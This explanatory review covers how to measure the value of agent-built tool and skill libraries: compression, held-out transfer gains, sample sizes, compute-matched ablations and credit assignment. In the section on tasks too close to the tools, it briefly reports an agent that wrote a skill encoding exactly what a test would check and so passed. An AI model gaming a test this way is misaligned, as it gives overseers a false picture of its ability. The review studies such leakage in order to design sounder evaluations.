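Compression does not measure correctness, because faulty programs that share a faulty function compress just as well as sound ones. Counting only programs that solved their tasks helps, but some functions produce the right answer on one task and fail on the next.

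Compression also does not measure difficulty. It gives 400 tokens of standard set-up code far more credit than a short formula, but reusing the formula may save more work, because an agent may need many attempts to find the formula and only one to write the set-up code.

The calculation also assumes that without the tool, the agent would have written the whole body each time. A general invoice parser is long because it handles many layouts, but an agent with one invoice needs code for only one layout. If that code took 60 tokens, the parser would save 8 × (60 − 5) − 400 = 40 tokens instead of 2,760.

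Finally, compression rewards a tool for fitting tasks that the agent has already solved, and later tasks may be different.

### Compressing tasks that have not arrived yet

Hernandez Cano and colleagues call the usual approach *retrospective* compression. They contrast it with *prospective* compression, which chooses the library with the highest expected compression utility over all tasks, including future ones. The scoring formula is the same, but the prospective version also requires a forecast of future tasks.

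To find out which one better describes how people build libraries, the researchers asked 60 participants to make black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants combined a few basic shapes using seven operations, such as adding, subtracting, reflecting and inverting. They could save anything they built as a "helper" and reuse it in later patterns.

Half of the participants worked through 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one. In this sequence, saving what had already proved useful was a good strategy. The other half worked through 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined a common shape with another shape in four fixed ways: adding the other shape, subtracting it, taking the overlap, or inverting the common shape before adding the other. The researchers made sure that building a pattern from another in its group was never shorter than building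 it from the common shape.

In this second sequence, a retrospective score initially undervalues the common shape. Suppose the common shape has size 5 and the first finished pattern has size 7. After one task, each has appeared once, so the shape scores 5 and the finished pattern scores 7. After all four tasks, the shape scores 5 × 4 = 20, while the finished pattern still scores 7. A learner who expects the next three tasks to share the shape will save it immediately, but the retrospective score ranks the finished pattern higher until the shape appears again.

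The researchers compared the participants with a retrospective compression algorithm and with GPT-5.2. The model wrote Python functions, either with or without access to the earlier tasks and solutions. The researchers also calculated how well the helpers that participants created most often compressed the entire sequence, including later patterns. They did the same for helpers chosen with hindsight, as an upper reference.

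In the first sequence, the participants' helpers and the retrospective algorithm's both came close to the helpers chosen with hindsight. In the second, the participants' helpers again came close and consistently beat the algorithm's. GPT-5.2's helpers compressed less well than the participants' in both sequences, even when the model had access to its earlier work.

Participants also saved steps by using their libraries. They averaged 3.9 steps per pattern in the first sequence and 4.5 in the second, compared with 8.6 and 9.6 for programs written only with basic shapes. Their step counts stayed roughly constant as the patterns became more complex. They built 92% of the patterns correctly in the first sequence and 82% in the second.

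This is good evidence that people do something other than the retrospective algorithm, but weaker evidence that they forecast tasks. The researchers did not build a model that makes such forecasts, so they could not test whether one would choose the same helpers. They also pooled the choices of 30 people per sequence, and the most popular helpers in a group may be better than those of a typical member. They ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, choosing the least capable version that could still complete the patterns, so the comparison doesn't show how well the strongest current models would choose.

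The study's main lesson for an agent's library is that a compression score depends on which tasks it covers. If future tasks will resemble past ones, the two kinds of compression give similar results. VeriBase relies on that resemblance when it keeps only functions and theorems with counterparts in at least three practice tasks. If the tasks are changing, the same rule will favour tools for tasks that no longer come up and reject a tool the agent would have used in the next ten tasks.

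### Tools A, B and C in tokens

The invented example gives the saving per call directly, so there is no need to infer it from the length of the code. Over the 100 later tasks, the token account is as follows:

| | Tool A: date wrapper | Tool B: invoice parser | Tool C: single-task code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by calls | 60 × 5 = 300 | 8 × 3,000 = 24,000 | 0 |
| Description in 100 tasks | −5,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
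| Making the tool | −200 | −20,000 | −10,000 |
| Total | −4,900 | −1,000 | −15,000 |

Tool A had by far the highest reuse count, but it ranks below B when each reuse is weighted by what it saves. Its 60 calls save 300 tokens in total, while its description uses 5,000 across all tasks. The agent would have to call A ten times in every task to make up for the description. A similar wrapper got a small positive score under compression because compression counts the tool's text only once, whereas the model has to read the description in every task.

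Tool B also loses tokens overall, but that is because of what it cost to make. Once the tool exists, those 20,000 tokens are gone whether the agent keeps it or not. The decision to keep it depends only on later savings and costs, as in Minton's formula. With the token cost of the description in place of the cost of checking a rule, the formula gives these values per task:

- A: 0.60 × 5 − 50 = −47 tokens
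- B: 0.08 × 3,000 − 50 = +190 tokens
- C: 0 × 0 − 50 = −50 tokens

The agent should therefore keep B and delete the other two. If invoices keep arriving at the same rate, B will have saved as many tokens as it used after 106 tasks, so the loss of 1,000 tokens comes mostly from stopping the count at 100.

The totals also count all tokens equally, although providers commonly charge less for tokens that a model reads than for tokens it generates. Suppose the descriptions cost a fifth as much per token as everything else in the table. Each description would then count as 1,000 tokens instead of 5,000, so B would have a net saving of 3,000 tokens, while A would still have a net loss of 900.

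None of these figures includes B's most important effect. The agent solved seven of the eight invoice tasks with the parser, compared with three without it. At the original prices, the four additional successes cost a total of 1,000 tokens, or 250 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a solved task is worth. If it is worth P tokens, then

value of B = 4P − 1,000

This is positive whenever P is above 250. A and C solve no additional tasks, so their values stay negative at any price.

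The value assigned to a solved task can also change how tools rank. Suppose a fourth tool saved a net 3,000 tokens without affecting any outcomes. It would rank above B only if a solved task were worth less than 1,000 tokens. A solved task is probably worth far more than that to a company that would otherwise have to pay someone to process the failed invoices, but it may be worth less to an agent that can try again using few tokens.

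After setting a price, we still need to find the number of additional successes. In the example, we know the agent would have solved three of the eight tasks without the parser. In practice, a log of the agent's work with the parser would show the seven successes but not how many of the tasks the agent would have solved without it, so someone has to run the tasks without the parser.

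## Measuring gains on held-out tasks

Running the same tasks with and without the library gives a direct estimate of what the library adds. The tasks should be held out, meaning they played no part in making the tools. An agent that has just solved a task can write a tool that solves it again, so testing on that task would mostly measure how well the agent can repeat its earlier solution.

### The procedure

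1. An agent works through one set of tasks and makes tools.
2. The researchers freeze the library, so that nothing changes it during the test.
3. A fixed agent, called the executor, attempts a second set of tasks with the library and again without it.
4. The researchers subtract one success rate from the other, and do the same for tokens or time.

The difference in success is the transfer gain:

transfer gain = success rate with the library − success rate without it

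The library stays fixed during the test, because changes to it would mix transfer with new learning, which task streams measure. The executor starts each task in a new session, because an agent that still had its earlier work in context could do well without opening the library. Its model and harness are the same in both conditions, and it can't see the reference solutions or the checks that grade its work.

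The same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of failures when the starting score is higher. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of the remaining failures, while going from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a normalised gain, which is the transfer gain divided by the failure rate without skills.

### Four distances of transfer

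The meaning of a gain depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the original ones. The table uses a parser that an agent wrote for one supplier's invoices as its example.

| What is new in the test | Example | What a gain allows one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Other invoices from the same supplier | The tool works beyond the values it was made on |
| The task, within the same family | Invoices with other layouts or currencies | The tool copes with the kinds of variation in the test |
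| The domain | Contracts or medical records | The tool captures something general about extracting data from documents |
| The model that uses the tool | A different model processes the invoices | The tool's usefulness doesn't depend on the model that made it |

A test can combine a new model with any of the other changes. A gain at a short distance is not evidence of a gain at a longer one. None of the studies below tests tools in a new domain. Some studies don't hold out tasks and only retest the agent on the task it wrote the skill for. A gain on this retest shows that the agent has become more reliable at that task.

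### New inputs and new tasks

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) tests skills mainly on new inputs. It has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms, and 100 instances that vary the data, numbers or wording. A model writes skills from a task description and one "seed" instance. It writes them in a single pass, revises them after trying them out, consults a teacher that has seen expert-written skills, or follows Anthropic's procedure for creating skills. Six Claude and Gemini models wrote skills in each of these ways, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all the resulting skills.

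Sonnet solved 10.2% of the instances without skills and 74.5% with skills written by human experts. With model-written skills, it averaged between 27.3% and 31.1%, depending on the method. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, which is 45% of the way from no skills to expert skills. The model-written skills also reduced the tokens used per instance from 727,000 to between 390,000 and 528,000 on average, not counting the tokens used to write the skills.

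These gains are larger than one should expect on ordinary work, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent failed at least half the time without a skill and that were solvable with the expert skills. Even so, model-written skills lowered accuracy in one category, which covers organising files and simulating temperatures. Sonnet solved 16.7% of those instances without skills and between 4.2% and 15.3% with them. Usage was again a poor guide to value. Sonnet used the skills written with Anthropic's procedure most often, but its average accuracy with them was the lowest of the four methods.

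The 100 instances include the seeds, but accuracy on the other instances was about the same as on the seeds. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the skills lacked part of the procedure that every instance needs, rather than overfitting to the seed. The similar accuracy may also mean that the new inputs posed little challenge to skills that worked on the seed.

*Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills transfer to new tasks of the same family. The tasks in a family share a goal but differ in what it takes to reach it. In one family, the agent has to recover a database from its log of recent changes, and the cases differ in how the log is encoded, how badly it is damaged and how much the agent must recover. A student model, Qwen3.7 Plus, practises on one case and writes a skill, while a stronger model, Qwen3.7 Max, reviews its work and gives advice. The student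 then attempts the held-out cases in new sessions, with only the finished skill to help it.

On 155 held-out cases in 22 families, the average share of checks passed was 72.3% without a skill and 80.1% or 80.5% with one, depending on how the researchers scheduled the advice. The share of cases in which every check passed rose from 32.5% to 49.5% or 50.8%. The gain is therefore about 8 points if partly correct work counts, and about 17 to 18 if it doesn't. The larger figure is probably more relevant to someone who would have to find and fix the remaining errors.

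When the stronger model wrote the skills itself, the gain was only 0.5 points, and scores on finance tasks fell by 5.5. This may be because the student learned through practice what it needed to have written down. However, the student had a public description of what would vary within each family, which an agent would not usually have. The results show that it could prepare for variation it knew about, but they don't show whether it could anticipate variation by itself.

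### When a different model uses the tools

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model didn't reliably write better skills for another model to use. Sonnet used all the skills, so the models that wrote them can be compared. Averaged over the four methods, Sonnet's accuracy was 31.0% with skills written by Claude Opus 4.6, 31.1% with those by the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and 26.9% with those by the still smaller Haiku 4.5.

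*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tools made of code. A model reads a plain-language description of what a set of tools should do, then designs and writes the tools. A fixed agent running the small model Qwen3-14B uses them to attempt the benchmark's tasks, and another model judges whether it succeeded. The agent also attempts the tasks with reference tools, and the final score is its success with the generated tools relative to the reference ones. The benchmark covers 86 tool sets, with 508 reference tools and 2,150 tasks.

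The score was 0.372 when GPT-5.1 wrote the tools in a single pass and 0.604, the highest in the study, when it could run and repair its code for up to ten steps. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same change raised the score from 0.103 to 0.581. A tool didn't have to be sound to be useful, since only about a quarter of GPT-5.1's repaired tools passed the strict tests, which include unusual and invalid inputs.

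The comparison with reference tools helps distinguish bad tools from a bad executor. If the agent succeeds with the reference tools and fails with the generated ones, the generated tools are the likely cause. But the score is not a transfer gain, because it doesn't include a run without tools. Some of the successes behind the 0.604 could be on tasks the agent would have solved without them.

### Skills from experts and skills from the agent itself

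Li and colleagues tested skills curated by people on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Gains were largest in the natural sciences (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7). In a flood-risk task, the skill specified the statistical distribution hydrologists use for such estimates, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

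Li and colleagues tested skills under favourable conditions. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter of the public supply by quality. They describe their result as an optimistic estimate of what skills do in ordinary use. This may partly explain why Han and colleagues found that public skills had almost no average effect in software engineering.

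The evidence on skills that agents write themselves is harder to interpret. The 1.3-point loss reported in Jiang and colleagues' survey came from an early version of SkillsBench. In the later version, one session of the agent reads the task and writes skills without solving it, and a new session then attempts the same task with those skills. Pass rates fell by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

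Li and colleagues then examined 12 runs with unusually large differences between conditions. Agents in Codex and Gemini CLI often never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, writing the skill could use up the run before the agent had produced an answer. Some skills were also wrong. One told the agent to treat the coordinates of a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the resulting mass wrong by a factor of 1,000 according to the test at the time. (The researchers later changed the test to accept that reading.)

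If agents commonly ignored the skills, their content can't explain most of the loss. Missing runs could account for at most about 3 points of Gemini's 11.5-point loss. The result is therefore better evidence against this way of producing and supplying skills than against self-written skills in general.

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) got positive results on 75 of the benchmark's tasks by having the agent solve each task before writing a skill based on the successful run. The agent then attempted the same task five more times. With all agents running on GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 6.5 points for the researchers' own system, MUSE-Autoskill, by 2.7 for Codex and by 1.8 for Claude Code.

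MUSE-Autoskill wrote skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. Without skills, it averaged 74.92% on those 47 and 46.95% on all 75. Since 74.92 × 47/75 = 46.95, it must have scored nothing on the other 28. The same calculation can be repeated for skills written by people:

| MUSE-Autoskill's average score | 47 tasks with a self-written skill | Other 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without skills | 74.9% | 0% |
| With skills written by people | 81.2% | about 24% |
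| With its own skills | 85.2% | no skill, counted as 0% |

The agent's own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve, more than skills written by people did, but only the human-written skills helped it with tasks it had never solved. Any method that needs a successful run to learn from has this limit.

The skills also saved tokens. On the 47 tasks, the median run used 499,000 tokens with a self-written skill and 579,000 without skills. Writing a skill took about 364,000 tokens, so at a saving of 80,000 per run, a skill would make up for them on its fifth use. In Codex, however, self-written skills raised the median from 325,000 tokens to 922,000, so reuse would never make up for the tokens used to write them.

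Lin and colleagues also gave the skills to a fourth agent, Hermes, which ran on the same model in a different harness. Its average score rose from 37.2% to 51.9% with MUSE-Autoskill's skills and to 46.0% with Claude Code's, but did not improve with Codex's. Some of the skills therefore work in another harness, but this comparison doesn't show whether they work with another model.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting on the same task may overstate the gains. They also ran the agents on SkillLearnBench, where MUSE-Autoskill solved 43 of the 100 instances without skills, 48 with its own skills and 72 with skills written by people.

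The main results for self-written skills are as follows:

| Study | Model that wrote and used the skills | Tested on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SkillsBench, reported in the survey by Jiang and colleagues | Several | The same task | −1.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same task, which the agent had not yet solved | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in three harnesses | The same task, which the agent had already solved | +1.8 to +6.5 |
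| Zhong and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6 without a teacher | Mostly new inputs, on tasks selected to need skills | +9.3 to +28.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.7 Plus with advice from a stronger model | New tasks of the same family | +7.8 and +8.2 |

There is now evidence that self-written skills can help. They helped when the agent wrote them from work it had carried out and checked, and also on tasks chosen because they were hard without a skill. In the studies that tested both kinds, skills written by people still led to much higher scores overall. Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested, so these results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 write skills.

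### Executors that are too weak or too strong

As the vitest example showed, a gain also depends on the executor. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of computer work into structured descriptions of each task's goals and steps. To test whether these descriptions were useful, they had GPT-5 mini write skills from them and attempt held-out instances from SkillLearnBench. It solved 18.57% of the instances with these skills, 14.29% with skills from the best alternative source, and 8.57% with no skills.

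Surprisingly, GPT-5 mini solved only 10.00% of the instances with the expert-written skills, even though these scored 93.59 out of 100 for coverage, the share of a task's key points that a skill contains. High coverage is partly expected, because the benchmark's method takes some of the key points from the expert skills themselves. Still, Zhong and colleagues measured almost the same coverage for the expert skills (92.77), and Sonnet 4.6 solved 74.5% of the instances with them, so the skills were good but GPT-5 mini could hardly use them.

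Three studies have now tested the expert skills of this benchmark with different executors:

| Executor | Solved without skills | Solved with expert skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8.6% | 10.0% | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 74.5% | +64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 in four harnesses | 33% to 43% | 63% to 72% | +29 to +33 |

The studies used different harnesses and did not all test the same instances, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large. The weakest executor gained almost nothing, while GPT-5.5 gained less than Sonnet mainly because it already solved many of the instances without help. A skill could not raise the success rate of an executor that already solved all of them, although it might still save tokens.

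In Li and colleagues' results, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also gained the least from skills, at 4.1 points. GLM 5.1, which started near the average, gained the most, at 25.7 points. However, GPT-5.5 had the best score without skills and still gained 15.8 points in the same harness, so a strong model may still lack specialised knowledge. Opus 4.7's gain varied with the harness, from 18.2 points in Claude Code to 11.1 in OpenHands.

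Anyone choosing tools for a particular agent should test them with that agent. Testing them with several models of different strengths helps show whether a poor result comes from the tools or the model using them.

### Tasks that are too close to the tools

A held-out test can overstate transfer if its tasks closely resemble those used to make the tools. In the extreme case, the tool contains the answer. Li and colleagues found an example in which an agent had to stop parts of a web page from jumping around. The agent wrote a skill in the same environment where a test would later grade its work, and the skill listed the faulty components and every page element the test would check. The agent then passed, although it had failed with the more general skill curated by people.

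New inputs are a good defence against stored answers, which usually fail when the correct answer changes, but they don't help if the same answer works for every instance. Li and colleagues also run an automatic check that rejects curated skills containing task-specific file names, numbers or outputs. Lin and colleagues inspected 50 of their system's skills by hand and found no stored answers, but some skills contained file names, folders or numerical ranges from the original run.

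Assumptions like these can cause failures even on the same task. One skill for controlling a heating system relied on a calibration method that had worked in the original run. When the agent used it again, measurement noise sometimes led to unstable settings, and the success rate fell from 80% to 20%.

Overlap between a skill and a test is harder to judge when the skill contains legitimate advice that happens to match the test. On the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains, pass rates rose by an average of 67 points. Li and colleagues found that some of the skills for these tasks specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the test checks. A specialist might well write down such details, and they are useful for that task, but the size of the gain is then a poor guide to how much the skill would help with another task in the same field.

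### How many tasks a test needs

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading result by chance. Suppose that the executor solves about half of the tasks. The result for each task is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If researchers run n tasks with the library and n different tasks without it, then

standard error of the gain = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. For a gain of 5 points to stand two standard errors from zero, the standard error must be 2.5 points, or 0.025:

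n = 0.5/0.025² = 800 tasks in each arm

A measured gain of 10 points needs 200 tasks per arm to reach the two-standard-error threshold, and a gain of 2 points needs 5,000. With 800 tasks per arm the threshold is 5 points, but that is not enough to detect a true 5-point gain reliably, because the measured gain will fall below 5 points by chance in about half of all experiments. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,600 tasks per arm.

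Most of the results above come from far fewer tasks. With 100 instances per arm, the standard error for MUSE-Autoskill's gain on SkillLearnBench is about 7 points by this method, so the rise from 43% to 48% could easily be chance, though the rise to 72% with human-written skills is unlikely to be. The percentages in the task-model study match 6, 7, 10 and 13 successes out of 70 instances. If the study did use 70 instances, the improvement from 14.29% to 18.57% is three more solved instances.

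### How pairing helps

All of these studies can measure gains more precisely than the calculation above implies because they run the same tasks in both conditions. In an unpaired test, one condition may get more of the hard tasks by chance. Pairing removes this source of error.

Let b be the share of tasks that the executor solves only with the library, and c the share that it solves only without it. Tasks with the same result in both conditions cancel out, so

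gain = b − c

standard error = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

If 80% of tasks have the same result in both conditions, with b = 12.5% and c = 7.5%, the gain is still 5 points, but putting it two standard errors from zero now takes only 316 tasks. If 90% have the same result, with b = 7.5% and c = 2.5%, it takes 156. Pairing gives almost no advantage if a task's result in one condition doesn't help predict its result in the other.

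Running each task several times also helps, but only up to a point. With k runs of each task in each condition,

standard error² = (variance of the true gain between tasks + variance between runs/k)/n

More runs per task shrink only the second term. If a library helps a lot with some tasks and harms others, the only way to estimate its average effect on new tasks more precisely is to test more tasks. Li and colleagues compute the error bars for each pass rate as if all 261 runs were independent, but these are three runs on each of 87 tasks, so the error bars are probably too narrow for conclusions about new tasks. But because they are computed separately for each condition, they also leave out the precision gained by comparing conditions on the same tasks.

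Cases in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so Zhu and colleagues don't treat their 155 cases as independent. They average the results within each family, draw 22 families at random with replacement, and compute the difference between two methods on those families. They repeat the draw many times, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Their student's skills scored 4.0 points higher than those from a method that extracts lessons from past runs, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.5.

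Results for single tasks need even more caution. Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task has 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop is four fewer passing runs. Some of these skills may have done harm, but chance could produce drops of this size.

### The gain for tools A, B and C

In the invented example, the agent solves four more of the 100 later tasks with the library than without it, all because of the invoice parser, B, so the transfer gain is 4 points. In an unpaired test with a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 7 points, too large to detect that gain. In a paired test where only those four results change, b = 4% and c = 0, so the standard error is about 2 points and the gain is barely detectable.

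That is the best case, because a real agent's results on some tasks would also change by chance. Testing only on the eight invoice tasks would raise the gain to 50 points, but the result would no longer reflect how rarely invoices come up. Both tests measure the gain from the library as a whole, so someone who saw only the two success rates could not tell that B had produced all of it, or that the agent could do without A and C.

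## Removing the library, or one tool, and comparing

An agent may do better with its library for reasons unrelated to the stored tools. Systems that build libraries usually also make more attempts, check more of their own work and use more tokens, and any of these can raise accuracy even if no tool is reused. An ablation can separate these effects by removing one component and keeping everything else the same. Removing the whole library shows what its tools contribute together. Researchers have to remove tools one at a time or in combinations to find out which ones account for the gain.

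### What has to stay the same

The agent without a library should get the same instructions, number of attempts and amount of computation as the agent with one. The original evaluations of TroVE and LEGO-Prover did not meet this standard. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and chooses the most common answer, but its developers compared it with a baseline that made five. More attempts usually make a majority vote more accurate. LEGO-Prover's developers compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that also turns English proofs into Isabelle proofs. They gave both methods the same number of proof attempts but did not count the computation used by LEGO-Prover's evolver, which by default runs twice as many processes as the prover. Each system appeared to gain about 11 percentage points over its baseline.

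Berlot-Attwell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the original ablations were not unreasonable but, in hindsight, removed too much. They recommend that an ablation change as little as possible.

Removing a library also shortens the prompt, which can affect accuracy by itself. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a placebo condition that controls for this by giving the agent three irrelevant skills of matching length. Skills found by keyword search never did better than the placebo or than having no skills. In a separate test, the one skill that a task needed was decisive, but only when the model lacked the knowledge in it.

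In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) points out that a description in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. To measure the effect of installing a library, researchers therefore have to remove the tools' names and descriptions along with the tools.

### LEGO-Prover without sharing, TroVE without imports

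Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested a version of LEGO-Prover that kept the prover and evolver but gave each problem its own databases. The system could still propose lemmas, retry failed ones and use lemmas in later attempts at the same problem, but it could not use a lemma from one problem in another. On 12 random problems, with 50 attempts at each and GPT-4o-mini as the model, this version solved only one problem fewer than the full system over two trials.

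Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also looked at the problems that only the full system solved. The only stored lemmas it might have used were very simple, such as a² ≥ 0, and its proofs justified these facts differently from the library. The researchers suggest that LEGO-Prover gains mainly from correcting itself, because the evolver keeps working on lemmas that the prover has requested or failed to prove.

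With only twelve problems, lemmas had less chance to be reused, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues repeated the ablation in 2026 on the full test set of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, using Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over three runs, the system solved 30.9% of the problems without sharing lemmas and 29.0% with sharing. This difference is within the variation between runs, so sharing lemmas had no measurable benefit.

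In the TroVE ablation, the researchers removed the attempts that draw on the library but kept the total at 15, with eight direct attempts and seven that wrote a new function. Accuracy rose in three of the four MATH subjects tested, significantly in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The full system was slightly better only in geometry, where its library contained just import statements. Overall, the attempts that used the library would have been more useful as ordinary attempts.

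### Giving both systems the same budget

In the 2026 study, the researchers also compared each system with a simpler baseline at roughly equal computation. They measured computation by the price of input and output tokens for commercial models, and by total tokens for open ones. By this measure, one LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computation as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, so they gave LEGO-Prover fewer attempts to match the budgets.

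| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, similar budget | LEGO-Prover, full budget | Smaller and full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 23.8% | 29.3% | $23 and $125 |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 15.3% | 27.8% | $17 and $218 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 15.3% | 30.6% | 7 and 109 million tokens |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 17.5% | 25.8% | $12 and $70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% | 40 and 243 million tokens |

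The first three models attempted only 10% or 20% of the test problems, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover did worse than Draft-Sketch-Prove even at its full budget. With GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3-14B, it was ahead at full budget, but its lead disappeared or reversed when the budgets were similar. It stayed ahead only with Llama 3.1.

Stopping LEGO-Prover early could be unfair if a library needs time to grow, so the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts. It generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout, although they could not afford the full comparison for o3-mini. With Llama 3.1, the extra attempts closed more than half of LEGO-Prover's lead. The ablation without sharing, also run with Llama 3.1, shows that the rest of the lead did not come from reusing lemmas across problems. The researchers speculate that Llama 3.1 is better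 at revising proofs than at writing them in one go.

AgentOptimizer had the most convincing reuse of the three systems but showed no advantage even before the researchers corrected for computation. With GPT-4o, it solved 64.2% of the geometry problems for $11.22, while the same model with an ordinary Python interpreter solved 66.3% for $1.28. Much of the $11.22 went into building the library. A longer series of problems would not have recovered that cost, because the library did not improve accuracy and reading it typically raised the cost of each problem by 17% to 40%.

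The results for TroVE are more mixed. With Llama 3.1, 15 direct attempts scored higher than TroVE in six of seven MATH subjects and on all three table benchmarks, including TabMWP, where they scored 64.1% and TroVE scored 57.2%. With the older CodeLlama, TroVE scored higher in four MATH subjects, and its clearest lead was in precalculus (20.4% against 15.4%). Stored functions are unlikely to explain that lead, since TroVE learned only one precalculus function in all the runs whose libraries the researchers examined. TroVE's attempts that write a new function are a more likely explanation.

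These results show that gains from extra computation can be mistaken for gains from library learning when the baseline gets less computation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stress that library learning with language models may still work. The tasks may also have offered little to reuse. To test this, they suggest building an artificial set of problems for which researchers know the right library in advance.

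### Two questions about cost

Whether to compare under an equal budget depends on the decision. Zhang distinguishes the total effect of a library from its effect under a budget cap. If a company is deciding whether to switch a library on, it can use a comparison without a cap, since the extra token use comes with the library, provided that the comparison reports this use as well as the gain. If the company has a fixed amount to spend on either a library or more attempts, it needs the comparison under a cap.

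Researchers have to set the cap in advance and decide how each system may spend it. They can't just select runs that used similar amounts, because the library affects how much a run uses. In practice, the match is often rough. Zhang cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues, who let the ordinary agent take 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened its view of each page. These changes could eliminate the augmented agents' advantage.

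### Improved and worsened tasks

A small average effect may come from a library that does nothing or from one that helps on some tasks and harms others. *The Regression Tax* (2026) separates these cases by reporting both "gains", the tasks that the agent solves only with skills, and "regressions", the tasks that it solves only without them.

These counts are easy to overinterpret because an agent's results also vary from run to run. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, with or without the library. Running each task once with the library and once without will produce about 25 gains and 25 regressions, even though the library has no effect. As Zhang notes, such counts describe the pairs of runs, not the share of tasks that the library makes harder. Estimating that share requires running each task repeatedly with and without the library.

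### Separating what a skill contains from the cost of finding it

An agent can fail to benefit from a library because its skills are poor or because it doesn't find the right one. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, designed an experiment to distinguish these causes. Each agent attempts each task in three conditions:

- with no skills;
- with the relevant skills, which a person has picked;
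- with a full library installed, from which the agent has to choose for itself.

The instructions are the same each time and never mention a skill, and the limits on steps, time and tokens are the same too. Two subtractions then give the quantities of interest:

value of the content = score with hand-picked skills − score with no skills

loss from having to find them = score with hand-picked skills − score with the full library

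If an agent scores 40% with no skills, 70% with hand-picked skills and 55% with the full library, the hand-picked skills add 30 points, and the agent loses 15 of those when it has to search for skills itself. Better descriptions or a better retriever might recover the 15 points, but improving the skills themselves would not.

Dong and colleagues also plan to run every condition with the agent's memory switched on and off. An agent with memory might not need a skill, because its notes from an earlier success can contain the same procedure. The plan covers 11 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each in four harnesses, with 3,168 runs in total. There are no results yet, and only four tasks so far, two from materials science and two from biology. Four tasks will provide little evidence about skills in general, however many runs there are.

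*Skill-Use* (2026) reports that as the library grew, almost all the loss came from runs in which the agent called no skill, mostly because it failed to recognise that any applied. With ten or more skills installed, the agent called the wrong one in at most a few percent of runs.

Logs of skill use can't replace a controlled comparison, because the agent decides when to open a skill. Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park in which runs that retrieved a skill succeeded more often than runs that didn't. Yet the agent did worse in the runs with retrieval than in paired runs of the same tasks with skills disabled, so those tasks must have been easier to begin with.

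Pairing doesn't fully solve this problem if researchers keep only the pairs in which the agent opened a skill. An agent might open skills mainly when a run is already going badly. The selected runs would then be unluckier than their partners without skills, and a useful skill could seem harmful.

### Leave-one-out values

To assign credit to single tools, let N be the set of all n tools in the library, and let v(S) be the agent's performance when only the tools in a set S are available. The leave-one-out value of tool i is the drop in performance when the agent loses that tool and keeps the others:

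leave-one-out value of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

In the invented example, the library adds four successes over 100 tasks. Removing the invoice parser, B, loses all four, so its leave-one-out value is 4. The date wrapper and the single-task code each have a value of 0. Unlike the reuse count, the leave-one-out value credits the whole gain to the tool that produced it.

Suppose the library also contains an exact copy of B under another name. If the agent loses either copy, it can solve the same tasks with the other. Both copies therefore have a leave-one-out value of 0, and so does every other tool. Deleting all tools with a value of 0 would empty the library and lose four successes. Deleting one copy and then measuring again would avoid this, because the remaining copy would have a value of 4.

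Tools that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose B works only with a function that turns scanned invoices into text. Removing either one loses all four successes, so each has a value of 4, and the values add up to twice the library's gain.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the tools to an empty library one by one and recording how much performance changes when tool i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

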